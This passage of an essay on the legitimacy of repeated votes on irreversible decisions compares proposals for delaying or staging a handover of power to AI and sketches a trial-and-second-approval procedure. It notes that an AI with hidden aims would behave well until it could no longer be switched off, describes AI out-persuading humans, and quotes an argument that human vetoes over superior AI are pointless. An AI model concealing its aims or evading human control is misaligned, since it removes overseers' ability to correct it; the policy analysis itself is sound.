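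Vobruba (2006), in *The Limits of Legitimation*, applies this reasoning to majority voting in the European Union. He hypothesizes, but does not test, that outvoted minorities accept a decision less readily if they believe it is irreversible, care about it more strongly than the majority does, or are concentrated in one territory. He also borrows a distinction from the sociologist Georg Simmel between two reasons for giving in. Some losers see the vote as the decision of a group to which they belong, while others give in only because they see that resistance would be useless, which Vobruba counts as subjugation. If he is right, calm after a vote is weak evidence of legitimacy, especially where the losers have little power.

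Requiring two majorities gives the minority one more chance to win. After the first defeat, its members know the question is still open, and they have until the second vote to publish evidence, raise money and persuade people. If they lose again, they are in the same position as if they had lost a single vote. The winners can no longer tell them they may win next time, but can say they had a fair second chance.

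That is a weaker reason to obey, but it has some force if the interval between votes gave the minority a real opportunity to persuade others. If the votes are only a few weeks apart, or one side controls the broadcasters throughout, the second majority adds no legitimacy to the first. Even in a fair series, people who expect to lose the last vote may refuse to take part, as independence supporters did in New Caledonia's third referendum.

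For the most basic questions of European integration, Vobruba recommended larger majorities and a right to leave. He called it almost absurd that European politics treated a no vote as provisional and a yes vote as final, since the decisions that affect everybody most ought to be the easiest to undo. The European constitution under discussion when he wrote failed, but the Lisbon Treaty kept its exit clause, which the United Kingdom used to leave the Union in 2020. A right to leave preserves the hope of reversal in a way that a second vote cannot, but it works only if the losers have somewhere to go, unlike a town downstream of a felled forest.

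Offe (2017) has since written that neither constitutional procedures nor the decisions they produce can have unquestionable validity. To be worth holding, a repeated vote only has to give losers a better reason to accept the result than the alternatives would.

How much most people care about better procedures is uncertain. Vobruba suggests that political elites judge legitimacy by how people took part, while the wider public judges it mainly by results and questions the procedure only after lasting disappointment. If so, the public may see a second vote on an irreversible measure as a formality until the measure has gone wrong and it is too late to reverse it.

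### Fifty-five per cent twice or eighty per cent once

Suppose a town votes on whether to cut down its ancient forest. In one version, voters approve the plan by 55 to 45, then approve it again by the same margin four years later. In the other, they approve it once by 80 to 20, and the cutting starts the next week.

The second yes vote, after four years of argument, may reflect a settled will, but the totals do not show whether the same people voted yes each time. If the same hundred people voted on both occasions and 55 voted yes each time, between 10 and 55 of them supported the felling twice. If 55 did, the town has a stable majority and an equally stable minority. If only 10 did, nearly everybody changed sides, the changes cancelled out, and hardly anyone has a settled view.

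The single vote of 80 to 20 could reflect a passing mood. If support fell as far as it did for Nevada's energy choice measure, only 41 per cent would still back the felling. But support fell far less in most of Nevada's second votes, so an 80 per cent majority would probably survive one. An 80 per cent vote after a year of open argument, with opponents campaigning, is better evidence of a settled view than one held two weeks after a storm brought down trees on a school.

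Offe's concern favours the single vote, because 20 people in a hundred lose the forest against their will instead of 45. The settled-will argument favours the double vote, or at least leaves the legitimacy of the single vote open until the town has voted again. Neither result is a satisfactory basis for an act that nobody can undo. The town can easily improve on the single vote by waiting and voting again, though this delays the decision. But even after a third and a fourth ballot on the 55 per cent measure, 45 people in a hundred may still object. A rule requiring a large majority twice would guard against a passing mood and leave fewer permanent losers, but it would also favour the status quo most strongly, which is Schwartzberg's complaint.

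### People who can never ratify

Most of the people who will live without the forest are not in either electorate. Holding two votes four years apart does little for them, because both electorates are mostly the same people. Apart from newcomers, the second adds only those who came of age in between, roughly one voter in twenty.

Andrae describes the people of a state as changing over time, so that current voters may restrict the options of those who come later. He quotes the political scientist Adam Przeworski's remark that in a democracy "nothing is decided definitively", and notes that this means little unless people can undo a decision's consequences as well as the decision itself. He also considers an imaginary vote in which all living and future generations take part. This has some use as a test of conscience, but living people would have to fill in the ballots for future generations,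 and would probably attribute their own preferences to them.

One reply is that every generation inherits things it did not choose, including its borders, its language and the location of its cities, and nobody thinks a railway needs the approval of people not yet born. This is true, so shaping the lives of later people cannot be wrong in itself. The objection to an irreversible decision must be that it removes their power to choose differently on something important.

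In a 2010 essay on representing future generations, the political theorist Dennis Thompson argues that democracies suffer from presentism, a bias in their laws in favour of people alive now. Citizens tend to prefer benefits that come soon, and politicians answer to those who can vote for them. Madison noticed part of the problem when he compared a short-lived assembly to a tenant engaged for one year, who cannot fairly be held responsible for improvements that take six. Andrae adds that some leaders make matters worse because they want to leave a monument. When the president of the European Central Bank called the euro irreversible in 2012, he was in effect saying that later generations would not have the option of abandoning it.

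Thompson doubts that present citizens can represent the preferences of people whose views they cannot know. He thinks they should instead act as trustees of the democratic process and leave later citizens with competent control over their own collective decisions. He also suggests that governments publish a statement explaining any harm their actions might do to that control.

Under Thompson's test, how much control a measure leaves to others matters more than how many majorities approved it. Sealing a waste repository settles one question but leaves later citizens free to govern themselves. Abolishing elections would fail the test even if ten successive parliaments approved it. A critic might object that a generation could hand on excellent institutions and a ruined coastline. Thompson could answer that people who must use all their resources to survive the damage have little real control,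 but that would stretch his test to cover nearly every kind of harm.

Holding the two votes 25 years apart would bring in voters under 43, who were too young to vote the first time or not yet born. In an ageing country, people old enough to have voted before would still outnumber them. Replacing the whole electorate would take about eighty years.

A vote in each generation would require a fresh majority every time, unlike the ratification of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment, in which approvals that states gave in the eighteenth century still counted two hundred years later. But the town would wait 25 years for any benefit, and for a proposal to save something, such as a dying species, a wait that long amounts to a refusal.

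If the effects of a decision last ten thousand years, as Andrae says of nuclear waste, they reach about 400 generations of 25 years each, so votes by two generations leave 398 with no say. The second vote can be evidence of what later people might accept, since the voters grew up with a proposal they did not make. But this evidence is weak, because their parents taught them, and it does not amount to consent by later generations.

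Votes a generation apart do protect people not yet born in another way, by making it harder for one unusually reckless generation to decide for all the rest. Suppose each of ten generations has an independent 10 per cent chance of approving an irreversible measure. The measure has about a 65 per cent chance of passing if a single approval is final, but only about an 8 per cent chance if two successive generations have to approve it. Generations influence one another, so the real difference would be smaller.

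## Proposals to delay or stage a handover of power to AI

Handing power to AI systems could constrain later generations more than felling a forest or sealing a repository, and no constitution or treaty sets out how to decide on it. Philosophers and AI researchers have proposed delays ranging from one month to a million years. Most proposals are clearer about when the delay should begin than about who could end it.

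### The long reflection

The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill want humanity to work out what it values before it does anything that would fix its long-term future, such as settling other star systems. They call this period of deliberation the long reflection. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord makes it the second of three stages. Humanity first reaches existential security, meaning that the risk of extinction or permanent collapse is low and stays low. It then considers what kind of future would be best, and only afterwards sets out to build it. Under this plan, a permanent handover of power to AI would have to wait, because it would settle much of what people were meant to be considering.

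Ord writes of centuries or more. In 2019 Hilary Greaves and colleagues suggested perhaps tens of thousands of years, and Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, thousands or millions. MacAskill mentioned a million years in a 2018 interview.

Ord thinks people should be confident enough about their broad aim before each bold and possibly irreversible step, but he does not think humanity has to finish reflecting before it does anything. The long reflection is therefore a standard for many separate decisions, with no fixed end date, no final vote and no body that could declare the standard met.

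The economist Robin Hanson objects to the whole idea in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* (2021). He argues that much irreversible change comes from many small choices that point the same way, with no single decision to postpone. A language can die out, for instance, because parents in thousands of households find another one more useful. Preventing such change for centuries would take strong control over the whole world, and a government with that much control might never give it up. People also learn what they value partly by trying things, which such a government would have to restrict.

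In *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, an online discussion, one participant traces the disagreement to values. Hanson has described a future economy run by computer copies of human minds, which would keep little of what people care about now, and he does not regard it as a bad outcome. People who want the future to reflect something like present values have more reason to accept a pause. This explains why the benefit of a pause does not persuade Hanson, but someone who shares Ord's values could still fear the world government. A better reply is to narrow the ban to a few acts, such as sending settlers beyond the solar system or giving AI systems permanent command of armies. Ordinary change could then continue, and enforcing the ban would take far less power.

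Dai has since criticised the long reflection on other grounds. *The Long (Self-)Correction* argues that humans themselves are unsafe, both as builders and overseers of powerful AI and as models for its values, and that a lack of time to think is not the main problem. If he is right, a later vote would mostly repeat the errors of the first, however long the wait between them. He also asks how long a simple pause on AI should last and what it is for.

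### A convention before the intelligence explosion

MacAskill has also sketched a much shorter pause. He thinks AI might speed up technological progress, including progress in AI itself, about as much as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did. He calls such a period the intelligence explosion and warns that it could force people to make many hard decisions within a few months or years.

Governments would agree in advance on signs that the explosion was starting, such as AI test scores, investment figures and economic data, and a panel of leading experts would make the final judgment. The United States would promise in advance to stop developing the most advanced AI for one month once the panel announced that the explosion had started. During that month it would host an international convention. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too, though MacAskill expects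 the United States would still make the main decisions.

The delegates would draft treaties on new weapons, resources in space, limits to further AI development, and the rights of AI systems that might be conscious. They would also consider how to protect democracy once armies and police forces no longer need people. If a month proved too short, they could extend the convention.

MacAskill wants the threshold to come early enough that no country is far ahead, so that threats such as withholding chip-making equipment still work. It should come late enough that politicians believe in the danger and delegates can use better AI advice than exists today. A fixed threshold would turn a gradual process into an event that governments and campaigners could prepare for. He thinks the United States would give up little, provided its lead was longer than the pause.

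A month is very short for this work. The convention that drafted the United States Constitution sat for nearly four months in 1787. The conference that completed the United Nations Charter in 1945 took two months, and the major powers had already prepared a draft. MacAskill expects that a planned convention would likewise encourage people to do most of the drafting in advance. He concedes that the plan fails if the intelligence explosion takes days, or if the leading country is only weeks ahead. One reader raised the opposite risk, that governments might wait for an explosion that never came and neglect dangers that build up slowly.

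The plan contains a pause but no second approval. National legislatures might give one when they ratify the treaties, but AI development could have resumed by then. MacAskill has said that he doesn't currently plan to take the idea further.

In *How to Make the Future Better*, published by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, MacAskill also proposes sunset clauses, under which major new laws and institutions would lapse after a set period, for example 20 years, unless approved again. The limit could instead be a set amount of computation, which would make sense if AI systems fit generations of argument into a few calendar years. He says nobody yet knows enough to make permanent decisions about AI rights, space resources or the governance of any national or international project to build advanced AI.

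His example is Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its founders began with interim agreements, opened talks on definitive ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. A similar time limit on a grant of power to AI systems would matter only if people could still enforce it when it expired.

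### A ban with two conditions

The Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, is the shortest and most demanding of the proposals. Superintelligence here means AI that greatly outperforms all humans at nearly every mental task. The statement's signatories ranged from the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio to Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump.

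The Statement on Superintelligence calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. The first condition concerns reliability and the second concerns legitimacy. Scientists and the public would judge different questions on different evidence, so the second judgment would be less likely to repeat the errors of the first than if the same people voted twice.

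But the statement does not specify who would judge whether either condition had been met. A government could count a favourable opinion poll as public support, or it could hold a referendum. The public would also need to be in favour only once, so a burst of enthusiasm after a medical breakthrough might be enough to end the ban. Under Nevada's rule, that support would have had to last two years.

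Because the ban applies to building superintelligence, it does not depend on anyone recognising a handover when it happens. That is an advantage if the point of no return comes when someone switches the system on, but the ban does not protect against a gradual transfer of decisions to AI systems below the level of superintelligence.

### A late and short pause

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that developers should move quickly at first and then wait. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. He considers only the interests of people now alive and leaves later generations for separate work.

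Bostrom's main model has two phases. Phase 1 lasts until developers have a system they could release, and Phase 2 is a deliberate pause before they release it widely. Safety researchers can study only weaker predecessors during Phase 1, but in Phase 2 they can examine the real system and use it in their research. Bostrom therefore assumes that safety progress in Phase 2 is very rapid for a few weeks or months, fast for about another year, and much slower after that.

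For a wide range of risks, the best pause in this model lasts from a few months to a few years. In some scenarios, speeding up Phase 1 is also worthwhile because it brings the productive early part of Phase 2 sooner. Bostrom summarizes this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If he is right that progress is fastest early in Phase 2, a ban on building superintelligence would hold back some of the research needed to lift it. His assumption is untested, though, and a system that is dangerous to study could get out of the laboratory during the pause.

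In another version of the model, developers test the system each time their work cuts the remaining risk by a fifth. A system with a 30 per cent chance of causing catastrophe fails a test 30 per cent of the time. The developers release the system after enough good results and otherwise keep working, so the release date depends on the evidence. The tests can identify a very dangerous system but cannot reliably distinguish a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one.

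Repeated tests resemble what Finland's safety regulator demanded at Onkalo, but that regulator is independent of the company that built the repository. Bostrom leaves the decision to company leaders or policymakers, and warns that testing is useful only if they are willing and able to act on the results.

He also compares three ways to pause. A company with a lead can use some of it to take extra precautions, and that pause ends automatically when a competitor catches up. A government can impose a moratorium, which may last longer but might exempt the military and shift the work there. An international ban can cover everyone, but tight enforcement could make it permanent. If two countries are equally advanced in AI, he thinks they might agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that the biggest computing centres are idle.

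### Handing over in steps

Some people who favour a handover still want it to happen in stages. Bentham's Bulldog would give AI systems most high-stakes decisions only once they are aligned and have succeeded with smaller decisions, such as those involved in running a company. The systems should also be good at moral philosophy, which professional philosophers could help to judge, and willing to revise their values. Their preferences should be stable, unlike those of today's systems, and they should be intelligent enough for the decisions people give them.

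Bentham's Bulldog suggests a period before a full handover in which people make most high-stakes decisions in consultation with AI. If the handover came early, the law should let humans take power back through something like a constitutional convention. Bentham's Bulldog also suggests that governments act only on plans that the leading models of several companies all support, while outside investigators check for collusion.

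Requiring several models to agree is a form of repeated approval. It would catch a plan that served one company's interests, but it would do less against mistakes the models shared. Companies that train on similar text with similar methods may well produce models that share mistakes. Running a company well is also limited evidence of how an AI system would behave once nobody could remove it, because managers can dismiss a system that performs badly.

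*Three thoughts on civilisational handoff*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, considers an emergency in which people might hand power to AI because they could not otherwise cope in time with an AI system beyond human control, or with a rival about to build one. It argues that this first handover should have minimal goals. The AI systems would end the immediate danger, prevent coups and protect public debate from superhuman persuasion, leaving anything larger for later.

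The AI systems would also use conservative means, staying at roughly human levels of intelligence and avoiding extreme economic growth or conditions very different from those in which people had come to trust them. These limits would apply because nobody could be sure that the systems would remain aligned at every level of ability. Larger projects, such as settling space, would have to wait, because they require a better understanding of human values, and reaching that understanding may require more technology and intelligence than conservative means allow.

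In this plan, the AI systems could return power to humans if they achieved the minimal goals, concluded that the handover had been a mistake, or could not make themselves trustworthy enough for the next stage. The post therefore advises against dismantling human institutions. But the AI systems decide when to return power, so the people who most need a second chance to approve the handover cannot insist on one.

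One commenter on the post adds that human competence may disappear while the institutions survive. Reviewing other people's solutions does not maintain the skill of producing them, and the loss is hard to notice because the reviews still sound competent. If the AI systems did well, paying to keep spare human capability would look wasteful. At the French waste store StocaMine, the right to retrieve the waste similarly remained after the ability to retrieve it was gone.

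| Proposal | What starts it | Length | Who decides | Second approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long reflection | Existential security | Centuries to a million years | Humanity, by no stated procedure | None |
| MacAskill's convention | An expert panel confirms a threshold | One month, extendable | Mainly the United States | None, unless legislatures ratify before work resumes |
| MacAskill's temporary commitments | A new law or institution | For example, 20 years | Whoever must reauthorise it | Yes, at each renewal |
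| Statement on Superintelligence | Immediate ban | Until scientists and the public agree | Nobody named | None; two conditions, each met once |
| Bostrom's late pause | A system ready for release | Months to a few years | Companies or governments | Repeated tests, but by the same decision-maker |
| Bentham's Bulldog's stages | The systems meet six conditions | Not fixed | Governments and companies | No fixed vote; a legal way to take power back |
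| Limited first handover | An emergency | Until the minimal goals are met | Humans at first, then the AI systems | Only if the systems hand power back |

### The lives lost while benefits wait

About 170,000 people die every day. Bostrom argues that superintelligence might cure disease and reverse ageing, so anyone who delays it has to count these deaths. If all the benefits were postponed by the full length of the delay, a month's delay would mean up to about five million more deaths, and a year's delay up to 62 million.

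His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. In the model, people live another 40 years on average without superintelligence. With it, death rates fall to those of healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries, and people live another 1,400 years on average. If a launch has probability x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when (1−x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, that is, when x is below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be about 33 per cent.

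A second model lets people wait while safety improves. The yearly chance of dying is 2.5 per cent before the launch and about 0.07 per cent after a successful one, and the risk of catastrophe falls by a constant proportion each year. Bostrom's formula then gives these best waiting times:

| Risk if launched now | Risk falls 1% a year | Falls 10% a year | Falls 50% a year | Falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
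| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |

In this model, waiting gains too little when the risk falls very slowly, and a short wait is enough when it falls very fast. Launching is still dangerous on the best date. If the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, that date comes when the risk reaches about 19 per cent.

The model overstates the harm of short delays. It turns an average of 40 remaining years into a constant death rate of 2.5 per cent, but 170,000 deaths a day among eight billion people is about 0.75 per cent a year, because most people are far from old age. With that rate, under the same formula, it would be best to wait until the risk was about 6 per cent. The true figure is higher for long delays, since people now alive will age.

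On a rough comparison that counts only deaths among people now living, a one-month pause is justified if it lowers the chance that everyone dies by more than about 0.06 percentage points, and a one-year pause if it lowers it by more than about 0.75 points. These thresholds are low for a pause that achieves something, and Bostrom favours a short one. But a pause of several centuries cannot help anyone alive today, so the long reflection makes sense only to people who give later generations considerable weight.

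Bostrom showed in 2003 that if all possible future people count, even very long delays can be best when they lower the risk of extinction. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) found that a risk of a few per cent could be a reasonable gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors who valued their own survival should accept a higher risk. The acceptable risk therefore depends heavily on whose interests count.

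In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström rejects Bostrom's conclusion and calls the case for speeding up abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58 and refers to his own chances of living to 65, so his objection does not rest only on concern for people not yet born. A person who cares most about the next few years has less to gain from a possible 1,400-year life and more reason to want a delay. Another critic complained that the 97 per cent figure would justify killing nearly everyone to extend a few lives. Bostrom replied that he had not called such a risk acceptable, and that the model shows only the effect on average life expectancy.

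The comparison with surgery also leaves out consent. A patient who chooses a dangerous operation risks only her own life, while a company that launched superintelligence would risk everyone's. Bostrom acknowledges that people who are old, ill or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch than the young and comfortable, and that giving priority to the worst-off would shorten the wait. Supporters of delay have to explain why a dying person should accept it, much as opponents of assisted dying do. They can answer that an early launch would also endanger his grandchildren, but some dying people have no grandchildren, and some grandchildren would want him to live.

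A pause can also do more harm than the loss of time. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse a later one that would have helped. Work may move to secret programmes or less careful countries. Computer chips and methods may keep improving during the pause, so that AI makes a dangerous leap when the pause ends.

Bostrom also describes how a temporary pause might never end, because the people in charge could find a reason to extend it each time it was due to end. He thinks competition would probably prevent this unless one country or international body controlled the technology. A sunset clause on the pause would be another safeguard.

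### Agreements that depend on uncertainty

Waiting for more information usually improves a decision, as in the example of the forest and the flood survey. Fin Moorhouse describes an exception in Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026). Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will benefit. For example, a householder can insure against a lightning strike only before it happens.

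His main example is a deal between the United States and China. In it, each country has 10 units of resources and an even chance of gaining a large enough lead in AI to take 10,000 and leave the other with 1. Each tenfold increase matters equally to them, so going from 1 to 10 is worth as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. An even gamble between 1 and 10,000 would then be worth the same to them as a certain 100. If they agreed to share, each could have 5,000.

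The gain from a deal shrinks as the odds of winning become clearer. Once one side thinks its chance of winning is above about 92 per cent, it prefers the gamble to an equal split. It might still offer the other side a smaller share, but if it were nearly certain of winning, it would have little reason to offer anything. Moorhouse adds that an early deal would be good for the rest of the world, since two powers with different values leave more room for comparison and bargaining than one.

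A compulsory second vote could destroy such a deal. If both countries had to confirm it ten years later, the one that had pulled ahead could lawfully withdraw. They could avoid this by holding both votes before either had a clear lead. Agreeing early does not always prevent disputes, however, as New Caledonia's last referendum showed.

Moorhouse considers shorter agreements that the parties would renegotiate after about 20 years. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed a review after 30 years, which arguably helped governments sign before they knew what Antarctica's resources were worth. But new terms would favour whoever was stronger by then, and both sides might race for advantage as the deadline approached.

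Moorhouse takes seriously the danger of people deciding before they are wise enough. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the nation's wealth. Most people sold theirs almost at once for very little, and a few insiders became immensely rich. Private deals about future wealth could go wrong in the same way, so he suggests letting each person stake at most perhaps 10 per cent of their future claim and letting arbiters cancel deals that were clearly unwise from the start.

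A reader of the shorter version, Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, objected that powerful parties often break their promises. In reply, Moorhouse proposes keeping the two countries balanced as they grow, so that each can punish small breaches before they become decisive. He also imagines AI systems that would enforce the terms even against the government that built them, or a joint military force under their control. He is unsure whether any of this would work. If neither government could override the systems, using them to enforce the deal would itself hand one kind of power to AI, and people would need to ask how they could reverse it.

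### Is human control a safer default?

The usual case for waiting is that people can still choose while humans are in control. Bentham's Bulldog argues that leaving power with humans who may later pass it to AI is not obviously less risky than giving it to AI systems that may later pass it back. On this view, human values will drift over the centuries whether or not AI is in charge, unless somebody locks them in. Humans might also mistreat enormous numbers of conscious digital minds, as past societies mistreated people they did not regard as equals.

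Bentham's Bulldog doubts that a human veto would help once AI systems made better decisions than people, and compares it to letting an amateur overrule the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. Decisions may also be needed faster than any person can make them. A waiting period would then in effect reject good proposals, because opportunities to act or defend would pass.

One reply to the case for an early handover is that people who keep power this year can still hand it over next year, whereas people who have given it up to much more capable systems can recover it only if those systems cooperate. The risks of waiting and of handing over early are therefore unequal, even if humans and AI systems are equally likely to make mistakes. Bentham's Bulldog partly accepts this by asking for a legal way to reverse an early handover.

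The chess comparison is also weaker than it looks, because chess players agree on what counts as winning and Carlsen has no reason to lose on purpose, whereas people may be unsure whether a new AI system shares their aims. A veto that covered only irreversible acts would block some good proposals, but most of those could return later. The objection is strong for urgent decisions, which could not wait.

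Waiting may also be harder without AI help. *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* suggests that AI systems in charge might slow progress, because systems that shared human values would fear its speed and might negotiate a halt that humans had failed to reach. They might also be more trustworthy partners if others could inspect how they worked. One commenter doubted this last point, since people cannot read what training has produced in current systems.

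Human control could also become irreversible. A few officials with AI systems loyal only to them could keep power without relying on soldiers or workers who might refuse to obey. A delay that left those officials in charge would not protect anyone's chance to decide again. The case for waiting is strongest where many people, including those who lost the last vote, can still change the decision.

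## A staged global decision on AI succession, worked through

None of the proposals for slowing a handover of power to AI combines a trial, a wait and a second approval by different people. Constitutions, treaties and licensing laws already use all three devices, and the procedure below is only an illustration of how they might work together. It assumes that enough governments have agreed to follow it, and it leaves open who would approve the handover. An assembly of states would give Iceland the same weight as India, a world referendum would let a few populous countries decide, and a jury of citizens drawn by lot would depend heavily on whoever briefed it.

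### An illustrative procedure

| Step | What happens | What it is meant to catch |
|---|---|---|
| Ban by default | No government or company may give AI systems lasting control over major decisions | Handover by surprise, deadlock or neglect |
| First approval | The approving body votes on a text that fixes the powers, the trial and the results that would count as failure | Vague proposals, and proposals that cannot win even once |
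| Trial, one year | AI systems make decisions in one field, within limits, and officials can stop them | Faults that appear only in use |
| Wait, one year | People take the work back, and the organisers publish all the evidence | Passing enthusiasm, hidden failures and lost human skills |
| Second approval | A differently composed body votes on the same text or a narrower one | Mistakes that came from the first body's interests or loyalties |
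| Final step | Control passes in stages, with the irreversible one last | Faults that appear only on a larger scale, until the last stage |

The ban must name acts that an outsider could recognise, such as giving AI systems final command of armed forces, final authority over court rulings, or control over their own training and shutdown. Governments could still use AI for advice and ordinary administration. Because the ban is the default, a missed deadline leaves people in charge. This favours the status quo, and the people who would have gained most from AI decisions lose out while they wait.

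The first approval sets the criteria for judging the trial before anyone knows the results. The trial might count as a failure if officials have to overrule the systems more than a set number of times, or if the company that runs them conceals a fault. Nevada and Sweden allow no change of wording between votes, so correcting a drafting mistake means starting again. In this process, the second body could reduce the powers in the approved text but not add to them.

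Suppose the trial lets AI systems allocate the water of a river that several countries share. A cap on the volume the systems may divert limits the damage they can do, and they need a new permission for each further stage, as the operators of nuclear waste repositories do. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts surviving humans as permanently disempowered only if they have lost influence and have no realistic means of restoring it. By that test, a clause allowing officials to take back control makes the trial revocable only if those officials still have the staff, data and skill to run the river themselves.

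When the wait begins, officials therefore take back control and allocate the water without the AI systems for a year. Meanwhile, the organisers publish the full records of the trial and pay critics to examine them. If the officials can no longer do the work, the trial has failed, however well the systems performed.

Most members of the second body should have taken no part in the first vote, and they should not be chosen by the same people who chose the first body. If government delegates voted first, citizens drawn by lot could vote second. The benefit of a second vote falls to zero as the correlation between the errors in the two votes approaches 1, and changing the members is one way to lower that correlation.

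### Two votes with the same adviser

New members will repeat the old mistakes if they rely on the same sources. If most people in both bodies ask the same few AI systems to explain the text, a flaw in that advice will affect both votes. The companies that supply the advice also have an interest in whether AI systems are given power, and the systems may have one too.

AI systems are also good at changing minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), first published in June, reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a person or an AI system. A control group chatted with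 an AI system about a non-political topic.

| Human persuaders | Shift they produced, compared with the control group | Additional shift produced by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The human debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them spent about eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but this did not make them significantly more persuasive. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, professional fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7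 pence and AI raised it by about 21 pence.

The advantage seems to come from the volume of information. The AI systems wrote about 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. AI systems held to roughly the debaters' length and speed did no better than the coached debaters. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell when their partner was making things up. Publishing the evidence from a trial may therefore achieve little if most voters learn about it from a system that can produce dozens of plausible claims in a quarter of an hour.

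The effect faded, which is one reason to wait. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 people from the first three experiments again, five to ten months after their conversations. The shift produced by AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the shift produced by human persuaders from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. But people talk to AI more than once a year. A second campaign would bring new conversations just before the second vote, and nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

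The experiments probably overstate what would happen in a real campaign. Participants were paid to stay through a long conversation, while voters could leave at any time. The experiments also measured agreement on a scale rather than votes. In a campaign, both sides would have AI advocates, whose efforts might cancel out. But Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if both sides have equal access, the companies that build the systems can decide which positions the systems will argue for.

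The organisers could give the second body its own advisers. Some members could work only with human experts, and others with AI systems from companies and countries that had supplied nothing to the first body. The official channels could also limit AI systems to human length and speed, the only condition that removed their advantage. None of this would affect the conversations members have at home. Systems from different companies may also share mistakes, and human experts use AI systems too. A body that used no AI systems might understand the trial's records less well, so its errors would be more independent but more frequent.

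### A trial that people come to depend on

Even with independent advice, the second body may have no real choice left. A council that has let a timber company build a sawmill finds it harder to refuse a second felling permit, and a trial of AI government could create a stronger dependence than that within a year. Farmers would plant by the systems' forecasts, and the officials who used to negotiate over water would find other jobs.

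*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how this could become irreversible without anyone intending it. Institutions that regard human judgment as slow and expensive delegate more decisions to AI. People then lose the expertise and standing they would need to contest those decisions, which gives the institutions even more reason to delegate.

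A safety check at the start of the trial would not be enough, because the risk changes with use. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) makes this point about a system that can only give advice. The system's influence grows as users stop second-guessing it, and its answers affect how soon they stop. A test showing that no single answer can do much harm at launch is weak evidence of how much influence the system will have a year later.

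Some evidence on how people rely on AI already exists. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the AI assistant made by Anthropic, where two of them worked at the time. They looked for exchanges that could lead users to form false beliefs, make judgments that did not reflect their own values, or take actions they would not have chosen. In one of their examples, a person is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might wrongly tell her that the land is scrub, press her to put the economy first, or write a public comment that does not express her view.

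Fewer than one conversation in a thousand had severe potential of this kind. But among conversations that users chose to rate, moderate or severe cases appeared to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, and users rated them more favourably than average. Sharma and colleagues cannot say why the share rose, and a change in who leaves ratings might explain it. In most cases they measured the potential for harm, not harm itself. Still, the ratings suggest that people may not object to losing influence while it is happening, so high approval during a trial would be weak evidence that the trial had left them free to refuse.

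The year of human control is meant to prevent this. It would work better if officials also ran the river without AI for a week each month during the trial, to keep up their skills. But the cost of keeping a full human staff beside a system that outperforms it would be easy to attack in every budget debate.

The year without AI would also distort the vote. Suppose the systems had prevented floods that used to kill 200 people a year. Those deaths would resume during the wait, and voters might approve the final step just to stop them, without judging whether to give up control for good. The organisers could answer that voters should see what refusal would involve. But to avoid the distortion, the text would have to offer a third option, in which the systems controlled the river under annual renewal and gained no other powers. Supporters of a full handover would have little reason to include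 it.

A trial small enough to reverse also leaves open the most important question, which is how an AI system would behave once officials could no longer switch it off. A system with hidden aims would have a strong reason to behave well until then. Giving it more power would make the trial more realistic but also harder to reverse.

### Two years and six doublings

AI systems change while people deliberate. METR, a non-profit that tests these systems, measures the length of task a system can complete in half of its attempts, where length is the time a skilled person would need. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) estimates that a related measure, based on an 80 per cent success rate, doubles every 4.2 months. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gives roughly four months.

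At four months per doubling, the longest tasks AI systems can handle would become 64 times as long in the two years between the approvals. If the system in the trial could handle 16-hour tasks, its successors at the second vote could handle tasks of about a thousand hours, or half a year of full-time work. The estimate depends heavily on the period used to measure the trend. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR found a doubling time of 89 days since 2024 and about 196 days since 2019, which over two years give increases of nearly 300 times and about 13 times. The trend may not continue, and METR warned in May that its current tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

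The trial showed how one system behaved, but a successor that can pursue a plan for months could fail in ways the tested system could not, although a longer task limit does not by itself make a system more dangerous.

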